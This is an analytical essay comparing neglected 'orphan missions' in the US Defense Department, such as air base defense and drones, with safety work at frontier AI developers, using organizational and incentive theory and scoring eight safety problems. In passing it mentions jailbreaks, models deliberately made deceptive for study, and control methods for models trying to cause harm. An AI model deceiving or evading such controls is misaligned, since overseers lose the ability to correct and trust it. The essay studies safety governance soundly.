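# Which Safety Problems Become Orphan Missions Inside AI Developers

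## What is an orphan mission, and how are the Pentagon and AI developers organized?

An orphan mission is a task that an organization accepts as important but that no unit with people, money and authority treats as its own. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has a long record of such tasks and of attempts to find owners for them. Well-known cases include special operations and mine warfare. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are much younger and divide their safety work among teams with different jobs. No established literature connects the two subjects, so applying lessons from one to the other means reasoning by analogy, and the analogy is weak in places.

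The defense of air bases is a military example. Aircraft on the ground are easy targets, and few people in the Pentagon dispute that they should be protected from missiles and drones. *Air Base Defense* (Vick, Zeigler and colleagues, 2020), a study from the research organization RAND, traces seventy years of argument over who should protect them. The Army owned the surface-to-air missiles and, in RAND's account, was responsible for protecting Air Force bases with them, but it gave the job low priority and kept no forces for it. The Air Force stood to lose the aircraft but did not believe it had the authority to buy ground-based defenses.

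In July 2026, during the war with Iran, a missile and drone attack got through the defenses around Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan and killed three US soldiers (Barrett 2026, *US Air Force to stand up point defense career field*). Two months later, the Air Force's chief of staff, General Ken Wilsbach, announced a weapons system and a new career field for defending bases, with the career field to be operational within two years. He also acknowledged that the Air Force's lack of its own base defenses had been a factor in the destruction (Altman 2026, *Air Force Announces New Plans To Take Over Defending Its Own Bases*).

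Re-testing a model after release could become an orphan mission at an AI developer. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the non-profit SaferAI, tells developers to keep monitoring for danger after deployment, because new prompts, tools and surrounding software can make an unchanged model more capable. A developer would be unlikely to object. But suppose that a company gives a model a powerful new tool six months after launch. The people who tested the model have moved on to its successor, whose launch date depends on them. The product engineers are responsible for making sure the tool works. The enforcement staff look for customers who break the rules, and no customer has broken them so far. Everyone would welcome a re-test, but nobody has planned one for the quarter. This case is invented, and it would take evidence to show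 how closely it resembles any real company.

### Unassigned, under-resourced or overruled

A task can lack an owner for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Sometimes no unit has the job at all. Around 2020, Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted the analyst Todd Harrison as saying that joint command and control "has not been well-defined or assigned to the services". This mission area is roughly the networks that would let all the services share sensor data and direct forces together. An outsider could think it had an owner because several services were working on parts of it: the Air Force led the networking, the Navy worked on global strike concepts and the Army handled logistics.

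In other cases a unit has the job but lacks the resources to do it. Air base defense is one example if RAND is right about the assignment, which is disputed. Ferris (2025), in *Air Force Under Fire*, an essay by an Air Force security officer, points out that the Key West Agreement of 1948, which divided roles among the services, never explicitly gave the Army this mission. A 2010 Defense Department directive makes base defense a common duty of every service. On that reading, no single service is responsible for it. Under both accounts, though, the mission lacks resources. Ferris finds no budget to match its importance, and RAND found no dedicated forces.

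For a time, the assignment was even clear. In 1984 the two services signed a memorandum that gave the Army primary responsibility and allowed the Air Force to build its own close-in defenses if the Army fell short. Vick and colleagues found no measurable improvement at the bases as a result, and no record that the Air Force ever acted on that permission. Ferris adds that the joint working group the memorandum called for never met. Bad timing explains part of this, since the Army's new air defense gun, the Sergeant York, was canceled a year later and the Cold War ended soon after. Still, the episode is decent evidence that naming a responsible party does little by itself.

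A unit can also have the job and the staff but lack the authority to get its recommendations adopted. *Neglected Capabilities in the DOD* (Presley and Stinton 2008), a master's policy paper from Harvard, describes a task force that the Pentagon's acquisition chief created to coordinate drone programs across the services. The task force could only advise. Congress and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, both complained that this limited the Secretary of Defense's office. Some priority drone missions went neglected, while the services duplicated one another's work elsewhere. The equivalent in an AI company would be a testing team that recommends delaying a model that the company then releases on schedule. One such decision doesn't make the mission an orphan, because executives have to weigh safety against other aims and will sometimes be right to go ahead, but it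 becomes one when they routinely overrule the team.

An owner is a unit or person answerable for a problem who also has the staff, resources and authority to act on it. This definition is stricter than the usual one in risk management. Campos and colleagues define a "risk owner" as the person responsible for managing a particular risk, and suggest that developers keep a register listing each risk with its owner and an action plan with resources attached. A problem with a named owner is still an orphan if that person lacks the staff, resources or authority to act on it.

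### Neglect against need

Orphan missions are easy to miss because they usually receive some money. Presley and Stinton call a capability neglected when the department buys less of it than its strategy requires, or none, and buying more would make national defense more effective or more cost-efficient. A problem that extra money wouldn't help does not qualify, however small its budget.

Their case study of drones shows why funding has to be compared with need. Drone programs received about $3 billion for research and procurement in the 1990s, but the joint office in charge of mainstream drone purchases independently developed no aircraft that reached operational use. The Predator came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, outside the normal buying system. When the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began, US forces did not have enough drones, even though the Gulf War had shown their worth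 a decade earlier. Checking the 1990s budgets only for programs with no funding would have missed this problem.

Air base defense follows the same pattern with larger sums. *Assessing Progress on Air Base Defense* (Zeigler, Phillips, et al., 2025) puts average annual spending from 2019 to 2024 at $1.2 billion for active defenses, which shoot down or disable incoming weapons, and $0.8 billion for passive defenses, which help a base survive a hit. Budgets were rising, but improvements remained limited while the threat advanced substantially. Buying passive defenses had no strong advocate inside the Air Force, which kept deferring it until fiscal year 2024.

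To identify an orphan mission, someone has to decide what the need is, which is difficult. Wars settled that question for drones and air bases, but only after the shortfalls had done some harm. Presley and Stinton concede that uncertainty makes a bad allocation hard to identify while it is happening. The problem is worse in AI safety because people who work on it disagree about which dangers are real. The number of researchers and papers a company devotes to a risk doesn't show whether the company has it under control or has neglected it. A capability can also be under-resourced even when its owner is devoted to it, so neglect is a reason to suspect an orphan mission but doesn't prove one.

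### How the Pentagon divides its work

The department employs more than 2.8 million service members and civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025. Four of its parts and overseers are relevant here.

The services (Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) organize, train and equip forces. They recruit people, shape careers and buy most of the weapons. But eleven separate headquarters, called combatant commands, direct operations, each using forces from several services. Seven cover regions, including outer space, and four cover functions such as nuclear deterrence or transport. Orders go from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commander, bypassing the heads of the services.

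The Secretary has an office of civilian and political staff who make policy, plan, manage resources and evaluate programs. Congress passes the laws that authorize and fund the department's activities, and it holds hearings. The Senate confirms senior officials. Congress can also write a mission into law and fund it, which gives an orphan mission a possible patron outside the services' control.

The important division is between the services, which prepare the military, and the combatant commanders, who use it (Rumbaugh, 2014, *The Best Man for the Job?*). The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 strengthened the commanders' control of operations but left equipping the force to the services. So the commander who will need a weapon is seldom the person who decides whether to buy it. The main exception is Special Operations Command, which both develops and employs forces. In principle, the commands'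 needs drive what the department acquires, as the Congressional Research Service describes. A formal process exists for turning a joint need into a requirement, but it cannot compel a service to act, and Vick and colleagues doubted that it would improve air base defense without sustained support from the Army's leaders.

Rumbaugh found a sign of the services' independent power in who leads the commands. Since 1986, the Army, Navy and Air Force have held the posts in shares consistent with three in ten each, and the Marines have held the remaining tenth. The sample is small, and Rumbaugh admits that balance alone does not prove a bargain among the services, but such an even split would be surprising if merit were the only criterion.

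The Pentagon's structure does change. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September 2026 for a twelfth combatant command, for autonomous warfare. Drones, which the services treated as a sideline in the 1990s, may soon have a four-star officer to advocate for them.

### How a frontier developer divides its work

Developers name and group their teams differently and reorganize often, but the work is divided in a fairly standard way. It is easiest to follow stage by stage through a model's life.

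Developers start with pretraining, in which engineers collect enormous quantities of text and other data and use a great deal of computing power to train a network to predict it. The pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training teams then turn it into an assistant or an agent by training it on example answers, feedback from people or other models, and tasks that earn a reward for success. Much of what users notice about a model comes from this stage, including what it refuses to do, so largely the same people are responsible for making it useful and making it behave well.

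Alignment researchers study how to get models to pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to detect when they do not. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside the network. Some of their results are used in developing the next model, while others remain research. Dangerous-capability testers work on a narrower question, usually against a deadline. They test whether a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it could act outside its developer's control.

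After launch, other groups take over. Product teams build the apps and the interfaces that paying customers use to access the model. Misuse enforcement teams, which many companies call trust and safety, write the rules for users, watch for violations and close accounts. Policy staff deal with governments and the public. Senior management oversees all these groups, and the board of directors oversees management and can dismiss the chief executive. Some developers have added another body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Campos and colleagues say has a similar oversight role.

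AI developers resemble the Pentagon in that each team has its own product, schedule and standard of success, so a problem that crosses several teams, such as the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, has no obvious home. The differences are at least as large. Statutes define what the military services are for, whereas a team in a company exists because an executive wants it to. A chief executive could give an orphan safety problem an owner one week and remove that owner the next. Congress also sets the services' budgets, while a company's board oversees management and does not ordinarily set each team's budget.

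### Safety frameworks and release gates

One way developers tie some of this safety work to decisions is through a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the best-known early ones. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to publish their own.

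The frameworks use if-then rules. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example: if a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must have a specified level of security in place to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. The score measures the danger, and once a developer has fixed any two of the danger, the level of protection and the tolerable risk, the third follows. Few real frameworks were this explicit. When Campos and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025, they found no well-defined risk tolerance and no systematic way of identifying risks. Companies have revised their frameworks since, but the second criticism matters for ownership because a risk that a developer hasn't identified has no threshold, so the framework gives no team a reason to test for it.

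A release gate is a check that a model must pass before deployment. Its strength depends mostly on what happens after a bad result. Campos and colleagues want clear go/no-go rules, separate people to advise on the decision and to make it, and a halt to development whenever the required safeguards are missing. They also want most of the preparation done before the final training run, when there is no pressure from a launch date. A strong gate gives its testers unusual leverage because the rest of the company has to wait for them. But a gate examines one model at one moment, so Campos and colleagues also ask for repeated measurement during training and after deployment, when no launch depends on the results.

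### What outsiders cannot see

RAND's researchers could add up six years of spending on air base defense because Congress appropriates the money in public. Frontier developers do not generally publish comparable figures for their safety work. Outsiders usually cannot learn how many people work on a given risk, what share of computing power they receive, or how often management has rejected their advice. They have to rely on indirect evidence from research papers, the documents that accompany new models, incident reports, news of reorganizations and the occasional angry resignation.

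This affects the three conditions unequally. A problem that no team has taken on may show up as a gap in what a company publishes, though the gap could also reflect secrecy. An understaffed team looks much like an adequately staffed one from outside. Outsiders tend to learn that a team was overruled only when somebody leaves and talks. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers disclose how they govern risk, as listed companies already do in their annual reports. That would help show who is responsible for what, but not whether they have enough staff or computing power to do the job.

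## Why do organizations neglect tasks that everyone agrees matter?

Two bodies of theory explain how an organization can neglect a task that everyone in it considers important. Political scientists who study government argue that agencies put their core missions first and give other work whatever resources are left. Economists who study incentives argue that individuals have limited effort and tend to direct it where somebody measures and rewards the result. Neither group had AI developers in mind, so applying their theories to these companies is inference.

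### Routines and bargaining

The political account owes much to *Essence of Decision* (1971), in which the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison tried to explain the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Analysts had usually treated a government as a single person who weighs the options and picks the best. Allison added two models that break the government into parts.

In the organizational-process model, leaders can't attend to everything, so they divide problems among large organizations that work fairly independently. Each organization needs standard procedures to coordinate hundreds of people reliably, and those procedures largely determine what it can do at short notice. Officials usually set budgets by slightly adjusting last year's figures. A new task is at a disadvantage even if nobody opposes it, because it has no procedures or previous budget to build on.

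One of Allison's examples is the US Army's intelligence staff before Pearl Harbor. In March 1940 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked for a branch to evaluate intelligence. The staff grew, but most of the new people joined its existing work against spies and subversion. At the end of 1941 that work was still almost the staff's only concern.

In the governmental-politics model, the officials in charge of these organizations share power and disagree about what to do, so they bargain, and the outcome is often something that none of them wanted. Allison summed up how an official's job shapes his opinions as "where you stand depends on where you sit". Hundreds of issues compete for attention, and an official who keeps losing arguments loses influence, so officials have reason to save their effort for fights they can win. Each of them therefore has little reason to fight for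 a task that falls between organizations.

Both models are less precise than they first appear. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, complained that the models' assumptions are often unclear and that many of Allison's hypotheses are only loosely connected to them. They also found that the two models overlap heavily, since either could describe many officials with conflicting goals and limited powers of calculation. Allison and a co-author published a revised edition in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that it left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

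Bendor and Hammond's most damaging objection is to Allison's inference that organizations with simple routines behave simply and predictably. Chess has only six kinds of pieces and a handful of rules, but nobody will ever exhaust its possibilities. Similarly, a simple rule that gave research a tenth of the Defense Department's budget every year would keep producing new weapons, each with its own procedures. An organization that runs on routines may therefore still take up new work, and the lack of a routine for a task does not guarantee its neglect. However, Bendor and Hammond thought the popular view that bureaucracies resist change was partly right, and Allison had offered his propositions only as tendencies.

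They also pointed out that teams can fail without any conflict. Even if everyone on a team wants the same thing, each member may have an imperfect view of a different part of the situation, and the team still has to settle who does what and who tells whom. In the invented case of the AI model that nobody planned to re-test, the cause could simply be that nobody had the job of noticing that a re-test was due.

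### Core missions and unwanted ones

Agencies do fight hard for some jobs. Officials approved a spy flight over western Cuba on October 4, 1962, but the flight that found the Soviet missiles did not take place until October 14, partly because the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly. Predicting which jobs agencies will fight over and which they will avoid requires knowing what each agency thinks it is for.

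Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, used the term "organizational essence" for the view that an agency's dominant group holds of what its missions and capabilities should be. The work at the center of that view is the agency's core mission. Halperin, Clapp and Kanter argue in the later edition of Halperin's book, *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, that an agency fights hardest for the capabilities its core mission needs and resists any attempt to take that mission away. It is often indifferent to other functions, and may try to get rid of one that draws people and money from the core. Sometimes, though, it keeps an unwanted function because a rival could use it to intrude on work the agency cares about. That function is then assigned to a unit that does little for it.

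The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that every organization has a culture, a lasting way of thinking about its central tasks, and that work outside this culture gets less energy and fewer resources. He also argued that agencies often care more about autonomy, including undisputed turf, than about growth. In his view, an executive who wants to protect that autonomy should be wary of joint ventures and of tasks that differ much from the agency's main work. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, resisted making the FBI responsible for drug enforcement.

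The desire for autonomy helps explain why an organization might refuse a mission that comes with money. After the attacks of September 2001, the Marine Corps stood to gain significant resources by working more closely with Special Operations Command. But it spent most of the next four years arguing against a formal special operations command of its own, according to *Movement and Maneuver*, a RAND study of competition among the services (Zimmerman, Jackson and colleagues, 2019). This is hard to explain if every bureaucrat wants a larger organization.

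In *The Masks of War* (1989), RAND analyst Carl Builder describes a Navy that reveres tradition and independent command at sea, an Air Force devoted to aircraft and technology, and an Army that sees itself as the nation's loyal servant. Each service also judges its own health differently. The Navy counts ships, while the Air Force worries more about whether its planes are the most advanced. A mission that adds nothing to those measures can decline without making the service feel weaker.

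Thirty years later, Zimmerman and colleagues checked these portraits against documents, interviews and workshops. They found that service personalities endure but evolve slowly, whereas Builder had treated them as largely fixed. The Air Force, for example, rejected unmanned aircraft for years and then decided they were a boon. The services were still the most powerful organizations in national defense, but their lead over the Secretary's office, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff had narrowed since the Goldwater-Nichols reforms of 1986.

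An organization's culture seems more useful for explaining why it neglects a mission than for predicting when it will stop. Zimmerman and colleagues admit that studying culture is a matter of interpretation, which leaves much room for hindsight. If a service ignores a mission, an analyst can blame its culture, and if the service later adopts the mission, the analyst can conclude that the culture has changed. In a fair test, the analyst would have to identify the organization's core mission before looking at what it neglects.

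### How a culture becomes a budget

Preferences like these turn into neglect through ordinary decisions about people and money, starting with who joins. People who believe in sea power are more likely to join the Navy, as Presley and Stinton point out, and training strengthens that belief. Both authors graduated from the Air Force Academy, where they repeatedly heard how air power had decided past wars.

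The officers who rise in a military service are usually the best at its main work, and they go on to judge the next generation. Time spent on other work tends to count for less. Zimmerman and colleagues found that, with some exceptions, the services still valued mid-career posts in joint organizations less than time in the service itself. Ambitious officers have good reason to avoid a neglected specialty, which leaves it with few senior people to argue for it.

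Most of the people who decide a military service's budget request have spent their careers on its core mission. The Air Force asks for aircraft, the Navy for ships and the Army for troops and tanks. Presley and Stinton stress that these requests are usually sincere. They are also hard to refute, because almost any weapon can contribute to a goal as broad as stopping hostile states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The neglected mission receives little money, so it has few posts and poor prospects of promotion, and the next request starts from there. General Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff, told Presley and Stinton that certain systems had been scarce and in high demand since he was a lieutenant, before the Vietnam War, and he saw this as a sign of the services' priorities.

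Military services also guard their share of the defense budget. Allison noted that the first Kennedy defense budget gave the Air Force about 4 percent more money but still provoked an outburst because the Air Force's share had fallen. A new shared mission can look like a loss to every service that might have to pay for it.

A program without a natural home can suffer from too many demands as well as from indifference. The Army canceled its Aquila reconnaissance drone in 1987, after spending $1 billion, largely because people kept adding missions to it. Presley and Stinton suspect that such programs are especially vulnerable to added requirements because no established group inside a service protects them.

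### Leaders who could overrule their bureaucracies

Krasner (1972) argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that leaders do not have to put up with this. The President appoints and can dismiss agency heads. He decides whose advice to hear, has a large say in budgets, and can give a task to a different agency or create a new one. Officials also do not always take the position that favors their own agency. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Secretary of Defense was much less eager to use force than the military. Two of the most important advisers, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to the President and had no agency to defend. Krasner added that routines cannot explain a sudden change such as President Nixon's visit to China.

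Krasner accepted that agencies sometimes act independently, but only where the President is not paying attention, and a President pays attention to what he values. If that is right, long neglect of a mission reflects its leader's priorities. Krasner feared that bureaucratic theories would give leaders an excuse for their failures, and a chief executive who blamed the company's structure for an orphan safety problem would be using that excuse.

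The objection is strong, but a leader can pay attention and still not be in control. In a newspaper article, *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments*, Gelb and Halperin (1972) described how CIA officials won approval for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. President Kennedy was skeptical and worried about how a complete failure would look. The officials used the need for secrecy to keep most of the government's experts out of the discussion, and they left no papers for anyone to analyze. They assured Kennedy that if the landing failed, the invaders could escape to nearby mountains and fight as guerrillas. But less than a third of the force had any guerrilla training, and an almost impenetrable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains.

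### What the leaders do not know

Presley and Stinton's explanation centers on a gap in knowledge. They use agency theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ. Their example is a homeowner who hires a real estate agent on a 6 percent commission. Accepting an offer $10,000 below the asking price costs the agent $600 and the owner $9,400, so the agent may prefer a quick sale. This hurts the owner only if he doesn't know that a better offer would probably come within a few weeks, and he usually hired an agent because he lacks that kind of knowledge.

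The Defense Department is the principal in this account, and the services are its agents. Neglect requires both a conflict of interest and an information gap. If the Secretary's office knew as much about weapons as the services do, it could see which requests were self-interested and fund the neglected capability instead. But the services employ most of the technical analysts. Presley and Stinton cite a case from Builder in which the Air Force kept changing the conditions of its modeling in the 1960s until the results favored bombers over submarine-launched missiles.

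A service can also appear to comply. Stan Horowitz, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, told Presley and Stinton that the services were skilled at applying "transformation paint" or "joint paint" to make an existing program look like an answer to the Secretary's latest priority. Political appointees leave after a few years, so a service that dislikes an instruction can often wait for the next administration.

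The theory suggests remedies such as clearer guidance from the Secretary and independent analysts who can check what the services report. An AI company has similar gaps, since the people who know most about a model's weaknesses are often the people building it. Some of them have probably chosen tests that make the model look good.

Even so, neglect probably does not require both conditions. The Pentagon had argued about the defense of its air bases for seventy years, so ignorance of the danger cannot be the main reason that the mission lacked forces. Part of the reason may be that the Secretary's office did not know which defenses were worth buying, which would fit the theory. But a leader can also understand a shortfall well and have more urgent uses for the money. And Bendor and Hammond's coordination problem shows that a task can go undone even when people's interests do not conflict at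 all. Agency theory describes one common cause of neglect, and giving leaders more information would not remove the others.

### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, set out the standard model of the incentive problem. Earlier models usually had a worker choosing how hard to work at one task. In this one, the worker has several tasks, some easier to measure than others, and a reward for one task can reduce the effort that goes into another. In the paper's best-known example, teachers who are paid according to test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

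A small illustration, much simpler than their model, shows how this works. One person divides her effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The amounts are t1 and t2. Each unit of measured effort earns a reward, a, which could be a bonus or a better chance of promotion. The unmeasured task earns nothing, but she cares about it, and her inner motivation is worth m = 0.3 per unit. Effort is tiring, at a cost of

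½t1² + ½t2² + ½t1t2.

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task harder than the last. The final term means that time on either task makes the other more tiring, as it would if both used the same working day. She chooses the effort that makes a·t1 + m·t2, minus this cost, as large as possible. At the best point, one more unit of effort on a task brings in exactly what it costs:

a = t1 + ½t2 and m = t2 + ½t1.

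Substituting t1 = a − ½t2 from the equation for the measured task into the one for the unmeasured task gives

t2 = (m − 0.5a) / 0.75.

The table gives her effort at three levels of reward, along with that of a colleague who has only the unmeasured task.

| Reward for measured task (a) | Her measured effort (t1) | Her unmeasured effort (t2) | Colleague's unmeasured effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.3 |
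| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the bottom row, she cares about the unmeasured task as much as she does in the top row, but she has stopped doing it. Her total effort has risen from about 0.33 to 0.6, so a manager who looked only at that would be pleased. Each extra unit of measured effort has reduced unmeasured effort by half a unit. If the employer values the unmeasured work more than twice as much as the measured work, a larger reward makes the employer worse off even before counting the cost of the effort. Holmström and Milgrom drew a similar conclusion from their fuller model, that weak incentives or a plain salary may be best when important work is hard to measure.

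Another solution is to divide the jobs. Her colleague's unmeasured work stays at 0.3 whatever the reward for the measured task, because he has no measured task to turn to. At a reward of 0.2 he does only slightly more unmeasured work than she does, but at 0.6 he does all of it. On this reasoning, separate safety jobs are most valuable in companies where the rewards for shipping a product are greatest. The protection lasts only while the job stays separate. If a manager asks the colleague to test the next model before its launch and judges him on meeting the deadline, he now has a measured task too, and his unmeasured work is likely to suffer even though both tasks count as safety.

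In the illustration, somebody has already created and funded the colleague's job. With an orphan mission, often nobody has. The illustration also doesn't show whether 0.3 is enough, since a problem might need ten times as much effort, or computing power that personal motivation can't supply. The colleague has no authority either, so even excellent findings could change nothing. And some work can't be separated cleanly, because a specialist who watches for problems in a product still needs help from the engineers who run it.

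The result also depends on the sign of the final term in the cost. If work on one task made the other easier, the sign would change and t2 would be (m + 0.5a) / 0.75. At a reward of 0.6 she would then put 0.8 into the unmeasured task, more than the specialist does. Rewarded work may make some safety work easier in this way. Customers want a model that follows instructions accurately, and the training that achieves this may also remove some dangerous behavior. The theory predicts neglect only where safety work competes with rewarded work for the same hours or computers.

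The economic and political accounts complement each other fairly well. Holmström and Milgrom explain how people respond to a reward, but they take the measured task as given. Halperin, Wilson and Builder help explain why an organization rewards some kinds of work and not others.

### Do theories of government fit young companies?

There are good reasons to doubt that the political theories carry over to AI developers. Wilson emphasized that government agencies cannot keep the money they earn, hire and fire freely or choose their own goals. Companies are much freer to do all three. Military officers typically join a service near the bottom and stay for decades, while an AI researcher who dislikes her employer's priorities can often move to a competitor. Compared with a military service, an AI company's outlook probably depends less on promotion and may depend more on hiring.

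Krasner's objection is stronger at companies whose founders are still in charge, because those founders can reorganize more freely than a President can. Founders with technical training may also be harder to mislead than a Secretary of Defense who depends on the military services for analysis. If a problem stays orphaned for years at such a company, the simplest explanation may be that the founder has other priorities.

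Part of this argument came from the study of business, however. Allison took much of the organizational-process model from Herbert Simon's work on organizations and from a study of business firms by Richard Cyert and James March. Company leaders, like government leaders, have limited time. As a developer grows from a few dozen people to thousands, its founder will know less about what each team is doing, and the company will rely more on routines to coordinate work.

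Safety may also be part of a developer's core mission. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) point out that several of the laboratories building advanced AI are also among the most prominent in warning about its risks, and that for some of them safety commentary is part of their commercial identity. Such a company would not treat all safety work as someone else's job. Halperin's idea, if it applies here, leads to a testable prediction that the dangers the founders worried about from the start should have committed owners, while dangers that came to light later or belong to a different discipline should find it harder to get one.

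### Duties that decay after someone has them

Barkett and colleagues offer a different theory of how AI developers could fail, borrowed from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster introduced the term "normalization of deviance", which describes how a practice that breaks a safety rule gradually comes to seem normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. The managers who approved the shuttle launch sincerely believed that it was safe.

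Engineers had documented damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued that the cold weather could make the seals fail. By then, engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. NASA overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

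Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in such cases and argue that all four are present in AI development. Pressure to produce makes caution look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance, as when a company treats an uneventful release as proof that its tests were good enough. The division of labor keeps information from people who could act on it, an effect Vaughan called structural secrecy. Independent oversight also weakens, partly because the companies define and conduct many of their own evaluations. The other cases they studied tended to involve only one of these mechanisms at a time. They consider AI developers more exposed because these companies are "adolescent institutions" with little operating experience on which to base standards.

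Normalization of deviance includes structural secrecy, which resembles Presley and Stinton's information gap, but the theory otherwise addresses a different problem from orphan missions. Engineers were responsible for the shuttle's seals, inspected them and objected to the launch. Their case shows how a duty that people already have can weaken. The theory is much less useful for explaining why a duty is never assigned, since a company cannot drift away from a standard it has never set. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship, and that they have the power to delay a release. This would help a team that managers keep overruling but would do little about a risk that no team has been told to examine.

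A single problem can pass through both conditions. A company might assign a task properly, then cut its staff a little after every uneventful release until the task has an owner in name only. To outsiders, it would look much like a task that never had an owner.

The evidence that such decay is already happening in AI companies is suggestive at best. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters, which can show how organizations drift into failure but not how often drifting organizations fail. They acknowledge that departures by safety researchers and revisions to safety frameworks are consistent with their theory, but also with companies learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they propose checking what prompts changes to the frameworks. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and moves by competitors if they are normalizing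 deviance. This test could detect a company weakening a promise over time, but not neglecting a risk that its framework never mentioned.

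## Which safety problems should lack an owner, and does the evidence agree?

If theories about neglected missions apply to AI developers, they should help predict which safety problems will lack an owner. Nobody seems to have published such a prediction, so the six warning signs below are inferred from the theories, and nobody has validated them as a test.

- No clear measure before release. If nobody can put a number on a problem while the model is still in development, effort will tend to drift toward work that has numbers, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model.
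- No release gate. A company has to find people for any check that a launch depends on. Other work can wait, and Allison's account of routines suggests that new work often will.
- Harm outside the product. Customers complain when a model fails them. Strangers are easier to ignore, and if several companies' systems contributed to the harm, each company can blame the others.
- A remedy that needs several teams or companies. Somebody has to bring them together, and all of them have other priorities.
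- No career reward. Researchers gain from papers, successful launches and the respect of colleagues. A problem that offers none of these will struggle to attract ambitious people, much like an unpopular specialty in a military service.
- Conflict with the core mission. Some remedies would slow, weaken or embarrass the company's main work.

The table applies the signs to eight problems. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Model organisms of misalignment are models in which researchers deliberately create a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to study it. Safety by design means replacing today's training methods with others that would offer stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs. Multi-agent risk arises when AI systems interact, and tests of each system alone may miss it. Post-deployment drift is a change after release in how a model behaves or how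 people use it, which makes earlier test results outdated. Societal harm spreads over many people or institutions and is hard to trace to a single conversation or user.

A score of 1 means that the sign is clearly present, ½ that it is partly present and 0 that it is mostly absent.

| Problem | No measure | No gate | Harm outside product | Several teams or companies | No career reward | Core conflict | Total |
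|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Biological and cyber testing | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Interpretability | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 2½ |
| Safety by design | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 4½ |
| Multi-agent risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 4½ |
| Post-deployment drift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 4½ |
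| Societal harm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 5 |

Jailbreak resistance scores low because testers can count how many attacks succeed, and a successful attack publicly embarrasses the company. It gets half a point for conflict because an overcautious model refuses harmless requests, which annoys customers. Multi-agent risk gets no points for conflict because customers want agents that work well together. Drift gets a full point for career reward because re-testing an old model seldom leads to a paper or a launch.

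Problems that score 2 or less should have an owner at most frontier developers, and problems that score 4 or more should lack one. Model organisms score in between, so the signs don't predict whether they have an owner.

These scores are rough. No theory justifies weighting the six signs equally, and the signs overlap, because a company can hardly build a gate around something it can't measure. The scores were also assigned with the evidence already available, so a match between the table and that evidence proves less than a successful forecast would. The mismatches are probably more informative than the matches.

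The prediction would be wrong if most frontier developers had a team for multi-agent risk, drift or societal harm with its own staff and computing power, and that team could delay a launch or get a product changed. It would also be wrong if nobody at these companies worked on jailbreaks or biological testing. A few papers or grants would not refute it, because orphan missions usually receive some money. The explanation behind the prediction would be doubtful if organizations with no products to launch neglected the same problems just as much.

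### What three developers published

Research papers are the easiest evidence for an outsider to collect. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for everything that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, and they searched a preprint server for papers with certain keywords in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They assigned each of the 80 papers they found to its best-fitting category.

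Training on human feedback accounted for 31 papers and interpretability for 19. Robustness, which includes resistance to jailbreaks, had 10, and safety evaluations, which include tests for biological and cyber capabilities, had 9. The other 11 papers included two on safety by design and one on model organisms. No papers covered multi-agent safety or control (methods for preventing a model from causing harm even if it is trying to).

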